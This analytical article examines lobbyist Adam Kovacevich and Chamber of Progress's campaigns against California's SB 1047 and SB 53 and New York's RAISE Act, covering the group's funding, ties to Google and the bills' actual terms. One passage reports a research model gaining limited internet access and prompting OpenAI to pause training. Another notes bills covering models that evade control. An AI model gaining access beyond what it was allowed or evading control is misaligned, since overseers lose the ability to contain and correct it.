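# Adam Kovacevich and Chamber of Progress against state AI safety bills

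## Who Adam Kovacevich is and whom Chamber of Progress represents

Adam Kovacevich is an American technology lobbyist who once ran policy strategy for Google in Washington. He now heads Chamber of Progress, an industry group that describes itself as center-left. The group has opposed several state bills that would place safety duties on companies that train the most powerful AI models: California's SB 1047 in 2024, California's SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. His staff made or signed much of the group's public commentary on these bills, though people often credit or blame Kovacevich for the whole campaign.

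### From Capitol Hill to Google

Kovacevich began as a press aide to moderate Democrats. According to *About Adam*, on his own website, he was a spokesman for Cal Dooley, a California congressman who helped found the centrist New Democrat Coalition. He also spoke for Senator Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, in the Senate and during Lieberman's 2004 presidential campaign. He then became communications director of the Information Technology Industry Council, one of the older lobbying associations for technology companies.

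Google hired Kovacevich in January 2007, and he stayed for twelve years, eventually leading a team of fifteen. ITIF's *Adam Kovacevich*, a biography published by a think tank whose board he has served on, says he was the company's seventh hire in Washington and ran its strategy during the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust investigation of 2011 to 2013. It also quotes the Wall Street Journal, which credited him with helping to build Google's influence operation into "one of the largest in the nation's capital."

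Kovacevich lists creating new advocacy organizations among his achievements at Google, on subjects such as copyright policy and the consumer benefits of new technology. So he had experience setting up groups that argue for policies a company likes, well before he set up one of his own.

After Google, he handled government relations for Lime, an electric scooter rental company that needs city permits to operate. He incorporated Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021, two months into the Biden administration.

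### Who pays

Chamber of Progress is a trade association, an organization that companies in an industry fund to argue for their shared interests before lawmakers, regulators, courts and the press. ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*, a page that collects the group's tax filings, lists it as a business league, the tax category that covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. The group calls the companies that fund it "partners."

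| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.15 million | none |
| 2021 | $10.6 million | $6.2 million |
| 2022 | $29.9 million | $24.2 million |
| 2023 | $8.7 million | $6.5 million |
| 2024 | $9.7 million | $8.2 million |

Chamber of Progress reported 98 percent of its 2024 revenue as payment for "program services," the category where trade associations normally record members' dues. It reported no contributions. The group does not publish what each partner pays.

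Chamber of Progress's finances were unusual in 2022. It spent $24.2 million, of which only about $1.6 million went to salaries. The group was then campaigning hard against antitrust bills in Congress aimed at Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, which may explain the spending, though the summary figures aren't detailed enough to confirm it. By 2024, the year of SB 1047, its revenue had fallen to about a third of the 2022 level, and that had to cover every issue it worked on in every state.

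At the launch, Axios, in *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), named thirteen partners, including Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber and smaller firms such as Instacart and Zillow. Two others, the self-driving car company Waymo and the drone company Wing, belong to Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2025, David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, named the venture capital firm a16z, Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple and Uber as partners. Meta (formerly Facebook) and Twitter were by then past partners.

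Few of these companies would have to do anything under the state safety bills. The bills cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which they identify mainly by the computing power used in training. The California bills set the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. Google, which makes the Gemini models, is clearly a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains such models rather than one that only builds products on them or uses them. Amazon also trains large general-purpose models. Meta, another such developer, was among the early partners. Dayen does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the partners.

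The rest have a less direct stake. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, and a16z owns shares in AI start-ups. Midjourney makes an image generator rather than a general-purpose model. Coinbase and Ripple are cryptocurrency companies and presumably joined for the group's work in that area.

### How independent the group is

Chamber of Progress says that the corporate partners that fund it "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions," and that it holds to its principles even when partners disagree. The statement appears, for instance, at the end of its press release on SB 1047, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which gives no example of such a disagreement.

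This seems accurate as a description of the formal arrangements. Kovacevich told Axios at the launch that companies would pay but would neither sit on the board nor vote on policy. The 2024 tax filing lists four unpaid directors, none of whom serves as a partner company's delegate. But the directors do know the industry. Two of them, Maura Corbett and Julie Samuels, have served since the beginning. Axios described both as longtime tech policy insiders, and Samuels at the time ran Tech NYC, an association for technology companies. A third founding director, Marvin Ammori, had been a legal adviser to Google and Apple.

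Kovacevich explained the purpose of the no-vote rule in *Adam Kovacevich*, an early 2022 interview with Debbie Frost for the magazine of the consultancy Brunswick. Asked about his plans for the group, he said he had watched other trade associations become paralyzed because their member companies kept vetoing one another. He added later that the companies under the least political pressure were often the ones urging an association not to take risks. The no-vote rule avoids that paralysis by denying companies a veto. Kovacevich told prospective partners that they should be "70% thrilled" to have "an effective bulldog" and "30% begrudgingly tolerant of the rest."

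The rule frees the group from its most cautious funders but does much less to free it from its funders as a whole. Companies have no vote, but they can stop paying if the group works against them. Because the group depends on dues, it has to keep enough companies at 70 percent.

Critics go further, most bluntly the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks corporate influence on government. In its *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), Henry Burke called Chamber of Progress a trade group modeled on the US Chamber of Commerce "but with a progressive facade," whose goal is to turn Silicon Valley's preferences into the Democratic platform. The piece is a polemic from one side of a running quarrel, and Kovacevich had earlier blamed the Project for Joe Biden's unpopularity. Much of Burke's evidence, such as a donation to the Republican congressman Jim Jordan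 and a friendship with the Republican senator Tom Cotton, concerns whether Kovacevich is a real progressive. That is a fair question to ask of someone who presents himself to Democrats as one of their own, but it has little to do with who decides the group's positions.

Dayen makes a more specific case about Google. He reports that several of Kovacevich's colleagues and board members worked with him at Google, and that leaked emails show the company and the group continuing to coordinate. In a 2021 email, a Google public affairs employee asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress and mentioned regular communication with the group. Dayen also points out that the group's lead outside lobbyist, Steve Elmendorf, works for Meta and Amazon and used to represent Google, and that a lawyer who co-wrote one of its court briefs was defending Google in an AI copyright case.

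Some of these ties are stronger evidence than others. Lobbyists and law firms have many clients, and that brief supported Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI. The emails and shared staff history are better evidence because they suggest that the people involved know each other well and talk often. None of this shows Google dictating a position, though it would hardly need to, since Chamber of Progress's founder spent twelve years making Google's case.

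Most of the work listed in Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources*, which covers letters, testimony and briefs up to mid-2024, closely matches its partners' business interests. The group opposed a driver pay bill in Seattle and delivery fee caps in Philadelphia, defended scooter rentals in San Francisco, and asked New York City to amend its law on short-term rentals. It warned that a federal antitrust bill would "break Amazon Prime." The list also includes items with no obvious commercial payoff, such as a letter on closing the wealth gap and another supporting a Connecticut housing bill.

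This fits Mother Jones's view, in *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan Is Leading Big Tech’s Bid* (2021), that the group's strategy from the start was to support parts of the Democratic agenda in order to fend off regulation of technology. "Front group" still seems the wrong term, because a front conceals who is behind it, and this group names its partners and calls itself a tech industry coalition. It is closer to a trade association with a Democratic style. Its backing and strategy are a reason to check its arguments about AI against the text of the bills, though they don't make those arguments wrong.

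### Who speaks on AI, and what they argue

Kovacevich is Chamber of Progress' chief executive and public face. Todd O'Boyle leads technology policy, which includes AI. He previously worked on Twitter's public policy team and in government relations at Lime, according to the group's staff biography, *Todd O’Boyle*. Jess Miers came from Google's public policy team and was the group's in-house lawyer until 2024, when she left to teach at the University of Akron. She also worked on the group's copyright campaign. Regional directors deal with the state legislatures, including Robert Singleton, who is listed in the 2024 tax filing as director for the western region.

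Chris MacKenzie, who used to run communications for Chamber of Progress, now does the same job on the other side of the debate for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, according to ARI's *Chris MacKenzie*.

The Federalist Society lists Kovacevich as a participant in an online event titled "What Should the Next Administration Do About AI?" His interview with Frost predates ChatGPT and does not address AI safety, but it is a good guide to what he thinks a sound technology law looks like. He gave the example of a rule for airlines. After passengers had spent hours stuck in planes on the tarmac, the government adopted a three-hour limit, and it did not break up or tax the airlines. He argued that the rule was narrow, that it worked, and that perhaps 90 percent of people supported it. He admitted that he did not know what the equivalent for technology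 would be.

The tarmac rule addressed a harm that passengers had already suffered. State AI safety bills mostly aim to prevent harms that have not happened yet, so someone who takes the tarmac rule as the model for regulation will probably dislike them from the start.

In the same interview, Kovacevich advised companies fighting a harmful policy to explain to consumers what the policy would do to the product. This advice is about persuasion and does not establish whether the predicted effect is real.

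The group generally holds that government should regulate harmful uses of AI models but not their development. Perault (2025) set out the same rule in more detail for a16z, one of the group's funders. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that no single law governs how companies build computers, yet someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it, and that legislators should treat AI the same way. The argument depends on comparing AI to computers. Governments regulate how companies design aircraft and test drugs long before anyone is harmed, because the harm from waiting would be too great. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether frontier models are more like computers or more like aircraft.

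The rule also favors some partners over others. It helps companies that train models, along with their suppliers and investors. A company like Intuit or Uber that builds products on somebody else's model is a user, and the rule would place more of the legal responsibility on users.

Two common practices, releasing open-weight models and fine-tuning, blur the line between building a model and using it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run or alter it. People often loosely call these models open source, though some come with restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) would reserve "open" for models that anyone may use for any purpose at no cost. Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does, and it is often done by someone other than the developer. If a stranger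 fine-tunes an open-weight model and then does damage with it, that person is both the harmful user and one of the model's builders, and the original developer may never hear of it. Chamber of Progress has an interest in how the law treats such cases. In March 2024 it filed a comment titled "Allow for Both Open and Closed AI Models" with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that was studying open-weight models.

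Congress could also set aside laws like California's and New York's, even after a governor has signed them, by passing a federal law that overrides them. This is called federal preemption.

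## The case against SB 1047: speculative harm, liability and open models

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions from then to the end of August, so an objection that fit the bill in March could be out of date by the summer. Todd O'Boyle signed Chamber of Progress's first letter objecting to the bill on March 11, before any of the amendments. The arguments below come from O'Boyle, Jess Miers and outsiders the group quoted, not from Kovacevich.

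### What the bill required in March and in August

When O'Boyle wrote, the version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) in print covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability."

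Four kinds of harm defined a hazardous capability:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without the model. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk remained, but had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and run tests after training.

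The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that passed in August, dropped the determination and required every developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. It kept most of the precautions and added a yearly outside audit starting in 2026.

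| | In print in March 2024 | Passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 FLOPs, or similar performance | More than 10^26 FLOPs and more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Fine-tuned models | Exempt from most duties as "derivative models," though the original developer had to guard against their misuse | Whoever fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, costing over $10 million, became its developer |
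| Safety paperwork | Positive determination certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Only models and copies the developer controlled |
| Cyberattacks that counted | $500 million in damage | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, where the model conducted the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it |
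| Penalties on developers | Up to 10 percent of development cost, 30 percent for later violations | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, 30 percent for later violations, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

People on both sides misdescribed the last of these changes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said the attorney general could now sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text limited the main civil penalties in roughly that way, but any death, injury or property damage caused by a violation was enough to trigger them, and the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* more accurately described the change as a limit on civil penalties.

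### Whether the harms were imaginary

In the March letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios "for which there is no basis in reality." O'Boyle repeated the point after the Assembly vote in August, saying in ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator" than with the real world.

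The argument is that regulation should address specific harms, that nobody has good reason to expect the harms in this bill, and that the state would therefore be imposing real costs for no benefit. No amendment could have met this objection, because it is an objection to having the bill at all. The films are a poor guide to the bill's text, though, because only one of the three harms it spelled out involved a machine acting on its own. A person using a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid is closer to ordinary crime.

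The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, quoted O'Boyle's phrase and contrasted it with public statements by leading AI researchers and executives. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as had the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Commenting on SB 1047, Hinton said the risks were "very real," and Bengio called the bill a practical way to test powerful systems. The analysis also noted that seven companies, including the group's partners Amazon and Google, had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models for biological and cyber risks before release.

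All this shows that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but not that a model could do the damage, and in 2024 probably none could. In its friendly analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. The coalition letter that Chamber of Progress joined in August called the harms "theoretical," which was fair at the time, but "no basis in reality" was a much stronger claim.

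ABC News also carried Wiener's reply that critics who really believed the risks were fake should have no problem with the bill. This doesn't quite work, because a developer would have paid for audits, protocols and record-keeping even if its model was harmless. The reply works better as a point about penalties, which required actual harm or an imminent threat.

The record since then has gone mostly against O'Boyle, especially on hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. A company may have commercial reasons to describe its product as dangerously powerful, so outside review counts for more. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the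 practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This was a small example of a developer losing some control over its model, a risk O'Boyle had described as machines "run amok."

Some evidence also supports his side. None of these episodes caused mass casualties or anything close to $500 million in damage. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims nobody intended, was low. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the claim, and its best guess in October was that Anthropic was right. But METR's main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that safeguards or alignment training had made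 them safe, and developers are working hard to make models more capable. The catastrophes are still hypothetical, but models already have some of the abilities that could lead to them, so a requirement to test for those abilities now looks much less like a response to science fiction.

### Answering for what other people do

The second complaint in O'Boyle's letter was that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm," including harm by third parties who later used the model. As evidence, he quoted the clause that counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after fine-tuning "by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities."

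Kovacevich picked the wrong clause to support his argument. It describes testers who probe a model to find out what it can do. It sets how thorough the developer's testing must be and doesn't make anybody liable for a customer's crime. The bill also covered only a short list of harms, with a very high threshold. Other parts of the March text supported his argument better. Before releasing a model that lacked a positive determination, a developer had to take reasonable measures to prevent individuals from using it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. This was a real burden for anyone releasing an open-weight model.

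The letter also said that a positive determination was "effectively impossible" before training and that the bill would therefore halt development. It was largely right about the determination, which the Senate Judiciary Committee itself expected most developers to be unable to make. But that did not mean development would halt, because a developer that failed to make the determination could still train its model under the safety rules. The Assembly committee removed the mechanism anyway in its June amendments, conceding in its analysis that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist.

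By then Chamber of Progress was also warning of criminal penalties. Its undated campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which quotes bill wording that the June amendments deleted, warned that a developer who failed to imagine every misuse could face a perjury charge and up to four years in prison. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires a willful statement that the speaker knows to be false. An honest mistake about what a model can do would not qualify, and from March 20 the bill also protected developers who reported good-faith errors. The August amendments then removed the perjury clause.

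Fine-tuning was a harder problem, and the Assembly committee's analysis partly supported the critics. The committee noted that under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 FLOPs to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the bill's training threshold. Yet OpenAI had told customers that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). If leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, that is about one part in 65 million of its original training data. The committee was not sure any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

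The final text eased this but did not remove it. Developers owed reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and were liable only for harm the model had materially enabled. They were not liable for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. They also could not use their terms of service to shift liability to customers, which must have been unwelcome to companies that believe, as Chamber of Progress does, that responsibility belongs with the user.

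Supporters thought that rule failed in the very cases the bill was for. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, asked whether California should regulate al-Qaeda if the group fine-tuned a Meta model for terrorism. Terrorism is already a crime, but people planning mass murder are unlikely to be deterred by a rule about how they may use software. The developer is the one party that can test the model beforehand and is likely to obey the law. O'Boyle's complaint had some force against the March text. The final text imposed nothing close to an impossible duty, so the complaint amounts to a preference about who should carry the responsibility, which is a legitimate subject for argument.

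### The phishing email

Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gave the most concrete example of the liability argument in a newspaper column that the group's campaign page quotes. In his example, a hacker who codes well but writes poor English wants to break into a city's wastewater plant. He writes all the malicious code himself, but has a model like ChatGPT write a professional-sounding email posing as the plant's IT director, which he uses to steal passwords. Ball warned that the model's developer might face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank heist.

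Suppose the bill covers the model and the attack does $500 million in damage. Under the March text, a capability is hazardous only if the attack would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. It probably would not have been, because a smaller model outside the bill or a friend with good English could have written the email. So the email is not evidence of a hazardous capability, and the developer has broken no duty by failing to prevent it. Perjury is even less likely, because the developer would have to have known the certification was false when making it. A prosecutor might have opened an investigation, since "significantly more difficult" is open to argument, but liability was unlikely.

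The developer is safer under the final text. It has no perjury clause, and a cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it or gives precise instructions for it, which a persuasive email does not do. The bill kept a catch-all for harms of comparable severity, which the attorney general could have tried to use, though a court would probably hesitate to let it override the specific limit on cyberattacks.

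The answer changes if the model does the difficult part. If it had worked out how to take over the plant's control systems, and the developer had never tested for that ability, the state would have had a serious case under the August text. The Mustang comparison is much less persuasive in that situation.

### Open-weight models

The March letter said little about open-weight releases except that policy should foster both open and closed models. The campaign page went further, mostly by quoting others, including Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model."

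The worry arises because a developer cannot recall weights it has published. The March text required developers to be able to shut down a model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person," without making clear which person. On a broad reading, no one could have complied after an open release. The June amendments limited the duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled, but left the words "a covered model" unqualified. Brookings acknowledges that the remaining wording could cause confusion. In August the Legislature limited the whole shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

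That settled the "kill switch" dispute but not the question of reasonable care. According to Brookings, a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this and published a model with dangerous abilities might well have lost a jury trial. The bill was meant to deter such releases, but the supporters' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said developers could open-source any covered model once they had tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked dangerous abilities.

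The main difficulty was with models of uncertain danger, which a cautious company might have kept closed. The final definitions were also unclear. Read literally, they excluded a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million from the category of "covered model derivative," even though cheap fine-tuning is the obvious way to misuse an open model. That looks like a drafting error, and the developer still had to assess how later modifications might make the original model dangerous. But a lawyer advising on an open release would have had to guess how a court would reconcile the two provisions.

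This was the group's best argument against the final bill, but the deterrent would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, or to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. The bill never took effect, so nobody can measure how many releases it would have stopped.

### Incumbents and startups

O'Boyle's letter claimed that SB 1047 gave "special treatment" to the largest existing models and models derived from them, and so would entrench the biggest companies. The campaign page repeated the claim and quoted Miers's warning that new developers would face severe penalties and heavy upfront costs before they knew whether their products were viable.

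The March text did exempt derivative models from most duties. But that helped any startup that built on somebody else's model, and Google would have had the same duties as a newcomer when it trained its next large model from scratch. One provision even favored developers that trailed others, by letting a developer make a positive determination if its model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than one that already had a determination. O'Boyle did not mention the exemption's actual defect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and call the copy a derivative. The June amendments closed that loophole and ended the unequal treatment.

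He also passed over a better argument, that the March text might eventually have covered small companies. It had no minimum cost, and it covered models that matched the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, which would become cheaper to build as training methods improved and computing prices fell. Legislators dealt with this by adding the $100 million floor, which was in the bill by early June. After that, Brookings was right to list the group's warning about new developers among the misunderstandings of the bill, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can afford an auditor.

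Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, which also counts against the suspicion that large AI companies wanted it as a barrier to competitors. Anthropic supported it after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported it too. The bill could still have hurt startups indirectly if developers had stopped publishing the open models that small companies build on. That objection depends on the argument about open weights, not on any advantage the bill gave to incumbents.

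### The campaign and the veto

The March letter did not slow the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9–0 on April 2, according to FastDemocracy, and the full Senate then passed it 32–1. Members of Congress joined the opposition over the summer. On August 19 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the latest amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but said "substantial problems" remained. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the final text 30–9 the next day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

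The group had already signed the coalition letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, together with NetChoice, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and others. It also released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

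His reasons overlap with the group's on one point. He objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. O'Boyle similarly complained that the bill regulated developers when it should have addressed harmful uses.

They disagreed on the rest. Newsom spoke of "real threats posed by the technology," which O'Boyle regarded as science fiction. Newsom also faulted the bill for leaving out smaller, specialized models, saying this might give the public a "false sense of security." Chamber of Progress had never asked for a bill that covered more companies. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely held Newsom's view, since opponents had wanted small developers left alone and supporters had readily agreed. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing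 Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, though he welcomed the governor's agreement that the risks were real.

It is hard to say how much Chamber of Progress influenced the outcome. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was," and Nancy Pelosi, OpenAI, Meta and several wealthy donors also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, as the group wanted, but rejected its main argument. He promised to work with the Legislature on AI safety the following year, when Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53.

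## The case against disclosure laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and other state bills

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around their recommendations. The rewritten bill mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, without setting the safety standard itself. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls SB 53 a pared-down SB 1047 that shifted the focus from strict safety requirements to transparency.

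Much of Chamber of Progress's case against SB 1047 concerned liability for what other people do with a model. SB 53 created no such liability, but the group still opposed it, along with New York's RAISE Act. The arguments below come from letters written in the group's name rather than from Kovacevich's own statements.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no opposition to that version by its April hearing, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 in May. Wiener added the disclosure rules on July 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

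The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the main terms in its September analysis:

- Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses.
- A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model.
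- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
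- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
- Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

The duty to follow the plan goes a little beyond disclosure. California doesn't tell large developers which tests to run, but a developer that promises a test and skips it has broken the law.

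### The letter against SB 53

Chamber of Progress wrote to legislators after SB 53 was amended in July, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted the letter in its analysis that month. Parts of the letter don't match the amended bill. The group attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold," but the July 8 text, as the committee summarized it, had only the 10^26 FLOP test. The final SB 1047 did have a cost threshold. The group also objected to the phrase "materially likely," where the July text had "foreseeable and material risk." The group wrote that the cost threshold decided "eligibility for protections," which seems to refer to the spring version of SB 53, which was mostly about protecting whistleblowers.

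The general point about thresholds is fair, because computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The governor's working group thought such thresholds might work best as a first filter. Chamber of Progress wanted a threshold based on what a model can do and how people use it. That would track the danger better, but developers would have to test their models to find out whether the law applied to them.

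The group also complained that the threshold might miss smaller models that pose real risks, a criticism Newsom had made of SB 1047. In the same letter, it complained that the bill would burden startups, though a law that covered the smaller models would have covered more startups.

The complaint that SB 53 would hurt startups was weak in July and became weaker. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote with its allies in August that it would not burden smaller companies, because anyone training models at the scale it covers spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Legislators first added a revenue threshold of $100 million and then raised it to $500 million. A startup that trains a very large model and earns less than $500 million still has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety plan.

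Chamber of Progress said the bill required companies to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario," much as it had said of SB 1047. The July text required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail," but only for catastrophic risks. The September amendments required less detail and let companies include their transparency reports in the model documentation that many already publish.

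The complaint about secrets was stronger. The group warned that rivals and hackers could learn from even the redacted reports, because companies had to give the "character and justification" of whatever they withheld. It didn't mention that companies owed this explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction allowed, so they didn't have to reveal a secret to explain why they were hiding it. But the July text also made companies publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, from which competitors could have learned about unreleased products. The final law has large developers send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence.

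The group again called the risks hypothetical. The committee had contrary evidence from Google, one of the group's partners, which had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an "early warning alert threshold" for helping with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies published these warnings voluntarily, in documents similar to those SB 53 makes large developers publish. Uncertainty about the risks is a much weaker argument against such a rule than it was against SB 1047, because people need test results to find out whether the risks are real.

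Chamber of Progress was partly right about liability. It said that companies could face "liability or investigation based on assumptions about what a model might enable," but SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for actual catastrophes, let alone hypothetical ones. The group also warned that disclosure would raise "legal and reputational risks," and it probably will. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that published safety policies could later help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. People who want developers to answer for harm will see that as an advantage.

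### Opposing the bill or amending it

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Chamber of Progress as opposed outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes to the bill.

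The next day, the Senate Rules Committee (2025) reprinted Chamber of Progress's summer letter as the only argument against the bill, but left the group off the list of opponents that staff had verified on September 9. The group certainly opposed the July version, but it is unclear whether it opposed the version that became law.

The groups that asked for amendments got much of what they wanted. In July the CalChamber coalition asked legislators to merge overlapping definitions, accept existing model documentation as a transparency report, exempt honest mistakes from the ban on misleading statements, and stop classifying contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules. By September the bill did all of these things in some form. It went further than the coalition had asked on contractors, removing them from the protections altogether, where the coalition had suggested a separate term covering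 both employees and contractors. Legislators had also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The coalition still wanted more, including time to correct violations before paying a fine and clearer limits on a developer's duties after someone else modifies its model.

Chamber of Progress proposed a different kind of threshold but otherwise mostly gave reasons to reject the bill. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Transformer that some of the industry critics were "just never going to be happy." That is unfair to the CalChamber coalition, which had stated its terms. It better describes Chamber of Progress, which holds that states should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone.

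Anthropic, which would have to comply with SB 53, supported it. In its letter to the committee, the company said the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It also argued that, without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic had an interest in the bill's passage, since the law makes its rivals bear costs that it was already paying. Still, the view of a company subject to the rules is useful evidence of whether they are workable, and Anthropic's support is hard to reconcile with Chamber of Progress's description of "impractical burdens."

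### The RAISE Act and the May 2025 letter

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the Legislature passed in June 2025. Like SB 53, it was mainly a transparency bill, but it kept more of SB 1047.

| | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models |
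| Safety plan | Describe the company's approach and follow it | Describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk |
| Release | No ban | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
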